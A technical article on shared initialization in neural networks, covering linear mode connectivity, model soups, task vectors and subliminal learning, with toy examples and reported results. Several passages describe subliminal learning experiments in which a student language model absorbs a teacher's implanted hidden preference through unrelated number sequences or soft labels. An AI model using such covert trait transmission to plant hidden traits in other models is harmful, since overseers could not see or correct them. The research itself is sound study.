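# Shared initialization in model merging, task arithmetic and subliminal trait transmission

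## What it means for two models to share a starting point

Two neural networks share a starting point when their training began from identical weights. This matters for model merging, which combines the weights of several trained networks into one network, for instance by averaging them, and for task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts the changes that further training made to a model's weights. Both operations often succeed on networks that descend from one pretrained model and usually fail on networks trained independently. A similar condition applies to subliminal learning, an effect reported in 2025 in which a language model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's hidden preferences, even though the outputs have nothing to do with them. This happened reliably only when both models came from the same base model. How far a shared starting point explains either finding is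 still in dispute, partly because the phrase "shared initialization" is used loosely.

### From random numbers to a fine-tuned model

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, sums the results in a set of units, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to every unit. In a language model, the final output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training measures the error of these outputs as a single number, the loss. Each training step then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

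Before the first training step, a program sets the model's weights to random values, which is called random initialization. A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes these values repeatable. The order of the training data is also chosen at random, and a seed can fix that too.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), for example, added 45 models to Pythia, a family of open language models. The new models come in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds per size. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents of about 300 billion tokens. Its weights were saved at 154 checkpoints, at step 0, at ten points before step 1,000, and every 1,000 steps from then on. The checkpoint from step 0 contains only the random initialization, and the one from step 143,000 is the finished base model.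 Models of the same size but with different seeds mostly reached similar accuracy, but their individual answers on two multiple-choice science tests agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text. Fine-tuning continues training from a pretrained checkpoint on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as medical questions or examples of polite conversation. When two models are trained further from the same pretrained checkpoint, that checkpoint is their common ancestor.

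Fine-tuning can change every weight, but a common method called LoRA uses fewer resources by freezing each original weight matrix W and training a small addition to it. The layer then uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and the width of B is the rank of the addition. The frozen weights remain identical to those of the starting model. For a 768 by 768 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 12,288, about 2 percent as many.

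Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. With hard labels, the student trains on tokens the teacher wrote. With soft labels, it trains on the teacher's probabilities. For example, a teacher might continue "My favourite animal is the" with "dog" at 60 percent and "cat" at 30 percent. A hard label records one sampled word, perhaps "dog", while a soft label contains both probabilities and those of every other token in the vocabulary.

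Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used both kinds. In their hard-label experiments a teacher with an implanted love of some animal produced number sequences, and the student trained on 10,000 of them after filtering. In the soft-label experiments the student itself continued short pieces of ordinary text while the frozen teacher supplied its probabilities at each position. Training then reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

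D(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ p_S(v) log [ p_S(v) / p_T(v) ],

where the sum runs over all tokens v, p_S is the student's probability and p_T the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere.

### Two meanings of "shared initialization"

In some papers the phrase means that two networks began from the same random weights, before any training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used it this way in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made two copies of an image classifier with random weights and trained the copies on the same images in different random orders. In a variation, they trained the network for some number of steps before copying it.

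In other work, the phrase means that two models began from the same pretrained checkpoint. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey, uses it this way and calls shared pretrained initialization the single most important factor in whether language models can be merged. The survey credits Frankle and colleagues with showing this for models fine-tuned from a shared initialization. But Frankle and colleagues studied image classifiers that split off from a common training run at the start or partway through, not specialized versions of a finished model, so the survey somewhat overstates their result.

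Sharing a pretrained checkpoint affects model averaging differently from sharing only random initial weights. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned image networks from one pretrained checkpoint on new data, including chest X-rays, clip art and quick sketches, and trained other networks on the same data from random weights. They then tested weighted averages of pairs of trained networks, which lie on the straight line between the two in weight space. Performance held up all along the line when both models were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, but collapsed in the middle when both were trained from random weights, even if they had started from the same random weights.

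Other measurements in the study support this. On clip art, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 between two networks trained from random weights. On chest X-rays the gap was much smaller, 200 compared with 255, so distance alone doesn't fully capture how the pairs differ. The contrast was sharper in the X-ray networks' internal features. In an early layer, a similarity index from 0 to 1 was 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.009 for the pair trained from random weights.

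Work on subliminal learning has the same ambiguity. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a small handwritten-digit classifier in which teacher and student start from the same reference weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) holds that the two models must share a weight initialization for a trait to pass. In the usual experiment with language models, however, teacher and student are two copies of a finished base model. They share their initial random weights, but also the pretraining corpus, the data order and every pretraining update. An experiment that only compares "same model" with "different model" cannot show which of these matters.

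### Degrees of relatedness

Tang and colleagues studied shared starting points by varying what the models had in common. They used Pythia and PolyPythias models, along with OLMo models from DataDecide, a collection of models pretrained on different corpora.

| Relation | Random weights | Pretraining data | Example pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | same | same, in the same order | two copies of the finished Pythia-160M |
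| Same random weights, other data order | same | same corpus, reshuffled | Pythia-160M and a "data-seed" PolyPythia |
| Same random weights, other corpus | same | different | two OLMo-1B models from DataDecide |
| Other random weights, same data order | different | same, in the same order | two retrained Pythia-160M models |
| Other random weights and data order | different | same corpus, reshuffled | Pythia-160M and a "full-seed" PolyPythia |
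| Other size | cannot match | same corpus | Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M |
| Other architecture | cannot match | different | Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B |

Models of different sizes cannot share random initial weights because they differ in the number and width of their layers, so their weights cannot be matched one to one. Two checkpoints from a single run share all training up to the earlier checkpoint, and the later one is the result of continuing to train from there.

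It can be surprisingly hard to tell where a given pair belongs in this table. The PolyPythias include "weight-seed" models, which were supposed to share Pythia-160M's data order but start from different random weights. Tang and colleagues compared the files and found that at step 0 the weights differed by about √2 times their own size, as expected for unrelated random draws (two high-dimensional random vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular, so the distance follows from the Pythagorean theorem). By step 1, however, something had reset the weights, and they were identical to Pythia-160M's.

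To check that the finished models came from the reset weights, the researchers looked at rows of the vocabulary table that stand for no token in the data. Training shrinks these rows but never changes their direction. The final rows pointed in the same direction as the rows at step 1, to more than eight decimal places. So the weight-seed models had the same initialization and data order as Pythia-160M after all.

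They were still not the same model. The optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, keeps a running record of earlier steps, and that record still included a step computed from the discarded random weights. By the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained on the data in a different order. Tang and colleagues also reran Pythia-160M with its original seeds and the same version of the training code, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. Preferences passed between the rerun and the original only about as strongly as between models that share random weights but differ in data order. A matching seed is therefore weak evidence that two models match, and the dependable way to get a matching model is to copy the checkpoint.

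### Combining weights and training on outputs

An engineer can transfer what one model has learned to another by combining their weights directly or by training one on the other's outputs, which is called distillation. According to Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), distillation is slow and resource-intensive, while merging can transfer what networks with the same architecture have learned at once, parameter by parameter.

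A student model can be trained on a teacher's outputs even if the two don't share a starting point. The student never uses the teacher's weights, so it can be larger, smaller or of a different design. Training on hard labels requires only text. Training on soft labels also requires both models to number their tokens the same way, and for pairs with different vocabularies, Tang and colleagues computed the loss only over the tokens that matched between them. Experiments so far have given conflicting results on whether transmitting a hidden trait requires a shared starting point.

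*Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved markedly. A student built on Nemotron, another model, showed no effect, scoring 9.5 percent against 9.3 percent for a control student and 9.8 percent for the untouched base. In the same month, Tang and colleagues reported some transfer of animal preferences for every relation in the table, though with hard labels it was usually far weaker than between copies of one model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) more cautiously describes the effect as most consistent within one model, with transfer across models possible when the teacher's data cover a broad range of subjects.

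Combining weights, by contrast, depends on the two models matching. Averaging pairs each weight in one network with the weight in the same position in the other, so the networks must have the same shape and the paired weights must have comparable functions. A network with two hidden units can show what goes wrong when they don't.

Suppose the input is a single number x and the network has two hidden units, with weights 1 and −1. Each unit multiplies x by its weight and passes the result on if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative (a rectified unit). The output adds the two results with weights 1 and 1. For x = 3 the units give 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they give 0 and 3, so the output is 3 in both cases. The network computes |x|, the absolute value of x.

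Swapping the two hidden units changes the hidden weights to −1 and 1 and leaves the output weights at 1 and 1, so the network still computes |x|. But averaging the original and swapped networks gives hidden weights of 0 and 0, and the result outputs 0 for every x. A fraction t of the way along the straight line from one network to the other, the network computes |1 − 2t| · |x|, so the error rises until the midpoint and then falls. Researchers call this kind of rise in error between two good networks a loss barrier.

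Permutation symmetry is the freedom to reorder a network's hidden units without changing the function it computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits Hecht-Nielsen with noting it in 1990 and describes it for a layer that computes σ(Wz + b), where W is the layer's weights, z its input, b a list of constants and σ the nonlinear rule. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, the reordered network has PW in place of W, Pb in place of b, and VPᵀ in place of the next layer's weights V. Because σ acts on each unit separately, reordering before or after it gives the same result. Pᵀ then restores the original order before V is applied, so the output is unchanged for every input.

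A layer of n units has n! such orderings, and the number for a whole network is the product across its layers. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^55109 equivalent arrangements for ResNet-50, a standard image network. By comparison, the observable universe contains at most an estimated 10^82 atoms. The arrangement a training run ends in depends only on the random seed, so two independent runs have practically no chance of ending in the same one.

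Rescaling weights, like reordering hidden units, can leave the function a network computes unchanged. The original network, with hidden weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1, computes |x|, and so does a network with hidden weights 2 and −2 and output weights ½ and ½. Averaging the two gives hidden weights 1.5 and −1.5 and output weights 0.75 and 0.75, so the merged network computes 1.125 · |x|, which is one eighth too large. Ainsworth and colleagues mention such rescalings but leave open how much they matter.

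Starting from a common checkpoint removes most of the difficulty in the small example. If two copies start with hidden weights 1 and −1, and fine-tuning moves one copy to 1.1 and −1 and the other to 1 and −0.9, their average has hidden weights 1.05 and −0.95 and still computes a function close to |x|. Song and Zheng give the same explanation for large models, that pretraining ties each hidden unit to a role and fine-tuning keeps it there. Two networks that share only their random initial weights also begin with their units in the same order, yet Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers between them. A plausible reason is that no unit has a role before training, so seeing the data in a different order can lead the same unit to different roles in the two networks.

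## Weight averaging up to 2020 and the discovery of linear mode connectivity

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to combine several neural networks often averaged their outputs. *Balancing Between Bagging and Bumping*, a conference paper from that decade, explains that relying on a single network was risky because a small change in the training data, or different random initial weights, could produce a very different network. Averaging outputs works however much the networks differ internally, but it requires storing and running all of them. In 1996, Utans proposed averaging the weights instead, which leaves one network to run. The quality of that network depends heavily on the initial weights of the originals, and researchers did not work out how until about 2020.

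### Federated averaging

Weight averaging found a practical use in federated learning, which trains one model on data that never leaves people's phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced a method for this called federated averaging. In each round, a server sends the current weights w to a random selection of devices. Device k trains them on its own n_k examples and sends back the result, w_k. The server then replaces w with the weighted average

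w_new = Σ (n_k / n) w_k,

where n is the total number of examples.

If every device takes only one training step, averaging their weights is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on all their data combined. Device k returns w_k = w − ηg_k, where g_k is the gradient of its loss and η the step size, so the average is w − η Σ (n_k / n) g_k. After the first step, the devices hold different weights and compute their gradients at different points, so the equivalence no longer holds. McMahan and colleagues wanted many local steps per round because phones have slow connections, and they reported needing 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than with single steps. They also warned that averaging networks could, in general, produce an arbitrarily bad model.

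To see how bad an averaged network could be, the researchers trained two small classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each had two hidden layers of 200 units and trained on 600 images that the other never saw. Training ran for 240 steps, or 20 passes over the images, which is about when such networks begin to overfit. The researchers then combined the two networks' weights, w and w′, as αw + (1 − α)w′ for 50 values of α between −0.2 and 1.2, and measured each resulting network's loss on the full MNIST training set.

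When the two networks started from different random weights, the loss rose steeply between them. When they started from the same random weights, their equal average had a much lower loss than either original. Nothing else differed between the two cases, so the starting weights account for the contrast. However, the test was lenient because it used small networks, easy images and a few hundred training steps. Federated averaging is an even easier case, because all devices restart from the same weights in every round and can drift apart only within that round.

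Some later systems have no server to hand out those common weights. In *Initialisation and Network Effects in Decentralised Federated Learning* (2024), each device drew its own random weights and then averaged with the devices it was connected to. The devices still learned, but the delay before learning took off scaled with the number of devices n as n^μ, for μ between 0.4 and 1. By that rule, going from 8 devices to 64 multiplies the delay by between 2.3 and 8. Repeated rounds of averaging and training can therefore overcome the handicap of different random starts, which a single average at the end of training cannot do.

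### Curved paths between independent networks

In 2018, two groups independently showed that paths of low loss connect the minima reached by separately trained networks. A common view around this time was that each network settled in its own minimum, with regions of high loss in between.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test error along the straight line between the weights of two copies of VGG-16, a standard image network, reached 90 percent, the same as random guessing. The worst errors for two newer designs were 80 and 66 percent.

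The researchers then looked for a bent path, which runs straight from the first network to a third set of weights θ, and straight from there to the second network. Both trained networks stay fixed, and only the bend θ moves. Each training step picks a random position t on the path, builds the network at that position, measures its loss on training images, and shifts θ to reduce that loss. Over many steps this minimises the average loss along the path,

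ℓ(θ) = E[ L(φ_θ(t)) ], with t uniform between 0 and 1,

where φ_θ(t) is the set of weights at position t and L is the loss. One bend was enough. For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant from one end to the other.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same result with a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones and adjusted each to reduce its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that it could not drift toward the low-loss regions at the ends. They added more networks wherever the loss between two neighbors was higher than expected. The training loss along the finished chains was essentially flat, while the test error rose slightly. They concluded that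 good solutions form one connected region. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later extended the result from single curves to multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained networks.

None of this makes it safe to average independent networks. The average of two sets of weights is the midpoint of the straight line between them, and the curved path doesn't pass through that point. Finding the curved path takes training data and, by Draxler and colleagues' estimate, about as much computation as training the network once. The two endpoints also don't determine where the bend lies. Garipov and colleagues trained two paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks and found the bends 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart.

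The small network from the previous section that computes |x| can show how a curved path between two networks can be good while the straight line between them is bad. Adding a third hidden unit with hidden weight 0 and output weight 0 doesn't change the network's output. With this unit, the hidden weights are (1, −1, 0) in one network and (−1, 1, 0) in the version with the first two units swapped, and both have output weights (1, 1, 0).

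One path between the two networks leaves the function unchanged. First, the third unit's hidden weight moves to 1, which has no effect because its output weight is 0. Then the first unit's output weight falls from 1 to 0 while the third's rises from 0 to 1. These two units compute the same thing, so their combined output stays the same. The first unit's output weight is now 0, so its hidden weight can move to −1, and the first unit can then replace the second in the same way. Finally, the second unit replaces the third, whose hidden weight returns to 0. The network computes |x| at every point on this path, whereas on the straight line the output still falls to 0 halfway.

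Spare units make the detour possible here. This fits an earlier experiment that Draxler and colleagues cite, in which barriers between solutions were high in a network with three hidden units and disappeared when it had more. Real paths do more than shuffle units, though. Garipov and colleagues combined the outputs of one endpoint with those of a network 40 percent of the way along the path, and the pair did as well as the two endpoints combined. The network partway along must therefore have made predictions that were usefully different from that endpoint's.

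### The loss barrier

Averaging depends on the loss along the straight line. For two networks with weights W₁ and W₂, the loss barrier is

B(W₁, W₂) = max { L(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [αL(W₁) + (1 − α)L(W₂)] },

where the maximum runs over all α from 0 to 1. The part in square brackets is the loss one would see if it changed evenly from one network to the other, so B is the largest rise above that even change. At either end the difference is zero, which means that B is never negative. Researchers call two trained networks linearly mode connected when B is close to zero, a "mode" being a solution that training finds.

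The two-unit versions of the |x| network are small enough to analyze by hand. The loss here is the squared error averaged over the inputs 2 and −2, both of which have a correct output of 2.

The endpoints, the original network and its swapped twin, both have a loss of 0. The midpoint network outputs 0 for both inputs, so its error is 2 on each and its loss is 4. The barrier is therefore 4.

The first of the previous section's two fine-tuned copies has hidden weights 1.1 and −1, and the second has 1 and −0.9. The first outputs 2.2 and 2, so its loss is (0.2² + 0²)/2 = 0.02. The second outputs 2 and 1.8, and its loss is also 0.02. Their average outputs 2.1 and 1.9 and has a loss of (0.1² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.01. The loss dips between the copies because each had an error that the other lacked, and averaging halved both errors. The barrier is therefore 0. McMahan and colleagues saw a similar dip between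 their digit classifiers with the same random start.

Permutation symmetry causes the whole barrier in the first pair. Later alignment methods, including one in Crisostomi's thesis, try to remove such barriers by matching up units before averaging.

### When two copies stop drifting apart

If two networks start from identical weights and then see their data in different orders, do they end up linearly connected? Frankle and colleagues devised a test for this, which they call instability analysis. It goes as follows:

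1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same dataset, but with different random data orders and different random alterations of the images, such as crops.
4. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the finished copies.

Instability is the highest error on the line between the two copies minus their average error. When both copies do equally well, this is the barrier formula with classification error in place of loss. Frankle and colleagues averaged instability over nine combinations of initial weights and data orders, and counted a network as stable when the result was below 2 percent. Setting k to 0 tests whether starting from the same random weights is enough for stability, and raising k shows how much shared training the copies need.

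With k at 0, only the smallest network, LeNet on MNIST, passed. Its error rose by less than one percentage point along the line. For every other network, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had started from the same random weights.

After a modest amount of shared training, all the networks passed. The table gives the earliest point in training from which copies of each network stayed connected, and the network's test error at that point and at the end of training.

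| Network | Images | Copies connect from | Share of training | Test error then | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% | random guessing | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

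ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and an epoch is one pass over the training data. These figures are based on errors on test images. Based on errors on training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 wasn't stable at any of the points tested.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies made later behaved differently only because they had less time to separate. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, they gave every pair of copies a full-length training run after the split, however late it came, and restarted the schedule of step sizes from the beginning. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones, so the effect came from the state of the network at the split rather than from the shorter remaining training.

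The copies were connected even though they had moved a long way after splitting. When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable, they were still closer to their random initial weights than to their final ones. Two copies of ResNet-20 that split at step 2,000 finished more than half as far from each other as the network travels during training. For ResNet-50, the figure was about a quarter. Yet every network on the line between such copies was as accurate as the copies themselves.

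Most of these networks could be averaged if they shared the early part of training, but not if they shared only their random initial weights. Someone who takes "shared initialization" in a merging paper to mean "the same random seed" would therefore get a useless average from two ResNet-20s, although the same method worked for McMahan and colleagues' digit classifiers.

### Networks that needed only the same random weights

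Fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer, had passed the test from random weights before LeNet did. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) reported this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, while studying why mathematical bounds on a network's test error are so loose. They started two networks from the same random weights and trained them on separate random draws of MNIST images until each classified 99 percent of its training images correctly by a wide margin.

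All the networks on the straight line between the two had the same test error as the endpoints. Nagarajan and Kolter took this to mean that, from a given random start, training explores a single low-error region regardless of which images are used. They also found that the distance between the two solutions grew with the number of training images per network, so this was another case in which connected networks were not close together.

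Frankle and colleagues described this as the only example of linear mode connectivity before their own work. Their results show that it doesn't extend to larger image tasks, but they don't settle why. The number of weights can't be the explanation, because LeNet, with 266,000 weights, passed from random weights, while ResNet-20, with 274,000, failed completely. Nagarajan and Kolter's networks, with 1,024 units in each hidden layer, had several million weights and also passed.

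The successful experiments, including McMahan and colleagues', all used MNIST. An easy task may leave a network with fewer different ways to solve it, or the simpler architectures may matter more. None of these experiments ran the straight-line test on the same network with both MNIST and harder images, so they can't separate the two explanations.

### Fine-tuning from a finished checkpoint

Frankle and colleagues trained their copies on the same task throughout. In transfer learning, a network is pretrained on one dataset and then fine-tuned on another, and the change of task could in principle break the connection between two fine-tuned copies. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in 2020 with ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. These networks were very similar to the ResNet-50 that Frankle and colleagues had found stable from 20 percent of training onwards, so a fully pretrained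 checkpoint should be well past the point after which copies stay connected.

Only the networks trained from random weights had barriers between them, as the previous section described. Starting those networks from the same random weights made the barriers slightly smaller, but they remained large. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' result for k = 0, which used different images and a different training recipe.

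The distances between networks in the previous section suggested that closeness doesn't fully explain the missing barrier, and the distances from the starting weights are stronger evidence. On clip art, the fine-tuned networks ended about a quarter as far from their starting weights as the networks trained from scratch did. On chest X-rays, they ended about 19 percent further away than the networks trained from scratch, but there was still no barrier between the fine-tuned networks.

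Neyshabur and colleagues describe the fine-tuned networks as lying in one "basin", a word they define more strictly than usual. Garipov and Draxler had shown that curved paths join almost any two solutions, so a basin defined as any connected area of low loss would include nearly every solution. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore require a basin to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Within the basin, the loss must differ from its mean by at most a small amount ε on average, and just outside it the loss must be at least 2ε higher. For two networks fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, the average test error in the basin was 21.1 percent, with ε below 0.4 percentage points. Pairs trained from random weights did not fit the definition for any reasonable ε.

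The fine-tuned networks sat near the edge of the basin. Along the straight line through two of them, performance was sometimes slightly better between the networks than at either one, but it soon got worse beyond them. This is a reason to expect averages of fine-tuned networks to perform well, and to be more careful about moving past them along the same line.

Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from checkpoints saved partway through pretraining. The gain in learning speed had levelled off by checkpoint 10, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until checkpoint 60. They suggest that the network enters its final basin at some point during pretraining and stays there during fine-tuning. This evidence is less direct than instability analysis, because learning speed and accuracy don't show whether there is a barrier between two fine-tuned networks.

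Their last set of comparisons most resembled what engineers now call merging. The photographs, clip art and quick sketches all show the same 345 kinds of object, so a network fine-tuned on one style can be tested on another. The researchers interpolated linearly between the weights of networks fine-tuned on different styles, for instance one on sketches and one on photographs, and tested the results on clip art, which neither had seen in fine-tuning. Accuracy rose towards the middle of the line. They concluded that networks fine-tuned on all three styles shared a single basin, and suggested that future work use such basins to improve ensembles and parallel training.

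## Model soups and task vectors, 2022

In 2022, overlapping groups of researchers, many of them at the University of Washington, published three methods that rely on the recent discovery that fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint have no loss barrier between them. The first averages models fine-tuned for the same task, the second adds and subtracts the changes that fine-tuning makes, and the third trains parts of a language model separately and then combines them.

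### Averaging instead of choosing

Engineers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate (step size) or the number of passes over the data. They keep the version that scores best on held-out data and discard the others. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the weights of these versions instead, and called the result a soup. Running a soup takes no more compute or memory than running one of the fine-tuned versions.

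A uniform soup averages every fine-tuned model, so a few bad ones can spoil it. The greedy soup avoids this as follows:

1. Rank the models by accuracy on held-out validation images.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model in the ranking with the current ingredients, and measure the validation accuracy of the result.
4. Keep that model as an ingredient if accuracy did not fall, and leave it out otherwise.
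5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every model has had a turn.

A greedy soup can't do worse than the best single model on the validation images, because the procedure starts with that model and adds another only if accuracy on those images doesn't drop.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The greedy soup included five of the 72 resulting models. The table compares it with the alternatives, including ensembles, which average the models' outputs instead of their weights. The last column is the average accuracy on five test sets that differ from ImageNet, including one of sketches.

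| Method | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedily chosen ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The soups helped most on images unlike their training data. On ImageNet, the greedy soup gained less than one percentage point of accuracy over the best single model, and a good ensemble beat it. Ensembling also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy, but souping did not.

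A greedy soup also set an ImageNet record. It averaged 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions of a much larger model, ViT-G, and reached 90.94 percent accuracy. The previous record was 90.88 percent, and the single version with the best validation accuracy reached 90.72 percent. Results on text were weaker. With BERT, an early language model, greedy soups gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two classification tasks and nothing on two others.

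Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint did not always average well. Wortsman and colleagues found error barriers between some of them, mainly those trained with high learning rates, which had moved far from the checkpoint. Averaging two models also helped little when their weights had changed in nearly the same direction, and helped more when the angle between their weight changes was closer to 90 degrees.

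The researchers also derived an approximation for when a soup of two models should match an ensemble of them. If a fraction α of the mixture comes from the second model, then

L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½ α(1 − α) · ( −d²L_soup/dα² + β² E[Var(Δf)] ).

L_soup is the loss with averaged weights and L_ens is the loss with averaged outputs. Δf is the difference between the two models' scores for each class. Var is the variance of this difference across classes, weighted by the soup's predicted probabilities, and E averages over inputs. The constant β adjusts how confident the predictions are. When the loss along the line between the models curves upwards like a bowl, the first term in brackets is negative and favours the soup. The second term is never negative and favours the ensemble, but it is small when the two models give similar outputs or the soup's predictions are confident. In tests, the approximation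 tracked the real difference well once the researchers excluded models trained with the highest learning rate.

### The task vector

A soup combines models trained for the same purpose. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models trained for different purposes by working with what fine-tuning had changed. For a checkpoint with weights θ_pre and a version with weights θ_ft fine-tuned on some task, the task vector is

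τ = θ_ft − θ_pre.

To edit the checkpoint, an engineer adds a scaled sum of task vectors to it:

θ_new = θ_pre + λ Σ τ_i.

The researchers chose λ by testing several values on held-out data. Adding a single task vector with λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and adding n task vectors with λ = 1/n gives the plain average of the n fine-tuned models. Subtracting a task vector should make the model worse at that task.

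The two-unit network that computes |x| can serve as a checkpoint. Its hidden weights are (1, −1), and its output weights are fixed at 1. Suppose fine-tuning on task A, which is to double the output for positive inputs, gives hidden weights (2, −1), and fine-tuning on task B, which is to triple the output for negative inputs, gives (1, −3). The task vectors are then (1, 0) and (0, −2).

Adding both task vectors to the checkpoint gives (2, −3). This network outputs 2x for positive inputs and 3|x| for negative ones, so it does both tasks, although no training run covered both. Subtracting task A's vector from the checkpoint gives (0, −1). This removes the network's ability on positive inputs, where it now outputs 0, but it still outputs |x| for negative ones.

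Suppose the engineer computes the vector for task A from the wrong ancestor, the swapped twin with hidden weights (−1, 1). Testing the twin's outputs would not reveal the mistake, because they match the true checkpoint's. The result is (2, −1) − (−1, 1) = (3, −2) instead of (1, 0). Subtracting this from the true checkpoint gives (−2, 1), a network that outputs x for positive inputs and 2|x| for negative ones. The subtraction should have removed the network's response to positive inputs and left its response to negative inputs unchanged, but it kept the first and doubled the second.

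In general, a task vector computed from the wrong ancestor is

θ_ft − θ_wrong = τ + (θ_pre − θ_wrong).

The vector (3, −2) includes the difference between the two ancestors, (2, −2), which has nothing to do with the task. The mistake stays hidden if the engineer adds the full vector back to the same wrong ancestor, because the sum is θ_ft again, but it shows up with any other scaling. Adding half of (3, −2) to the twin gives (0.5, 0), a network that outputs 0 for all negative inputs, whereas adding half of the true task vector to the true checkpoint gives the sensible (1.5, −1).

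### Subtraction, addition and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity scores, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model. An automatic classifier judged the toxicity of 1,000 texts from each model. To check for side effects, the researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 16 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 16 tokens, so lower is better.

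| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10^10 |

The random vector changed nothing, so the edit's direction mattered, not only its size. Training the model to raise its loss on toxic comments removed toxic text by destroying the model. Subtraction did better than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments on both measures. In absolute terms, though, subtraction reduced the count from 48 toxic texts to 8, as judged by a single classifier.

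Subtraction also worked on image models. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including recognizing cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. In the largest version they tested, subtracting a task's vector lowered accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 percent on average. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent, the same drop that a random vector of the same size caused.

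Adding the vectors for two of these tasks gave one model that kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the two specialized models' accuracy. With all eight vectors, the best combined model kept 91.2 percent. Vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, except when the tasks were similar, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that this is why the vectors interfere so little. Later theories of task arithmetic examine this idea more closely.

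The third operation builds a task vector by analogy. Suppose an engineer has labelled reviews from Amazon, which say whether each review is positive, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. The vector for judging Yelp reviews is then estimated as

τ(Yelp, judging) ≈ τ(Amazon, judging) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text),

where the "text" vectors come from ordinary language modelling on each site's reviews. With T5-base, a text model, the analogy reached 93.0 percent on Yelp, compared with 92.3 percent for the model trained on Amazon labels and 93.4 percent for one trained on Yelp labels. With T5-large the gain was only 0.1 points. A similar analogy between photographs and sketches raised CLIP's accuracy on a missing category, such as sketches of lions, by 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting 100 labelled examples would.

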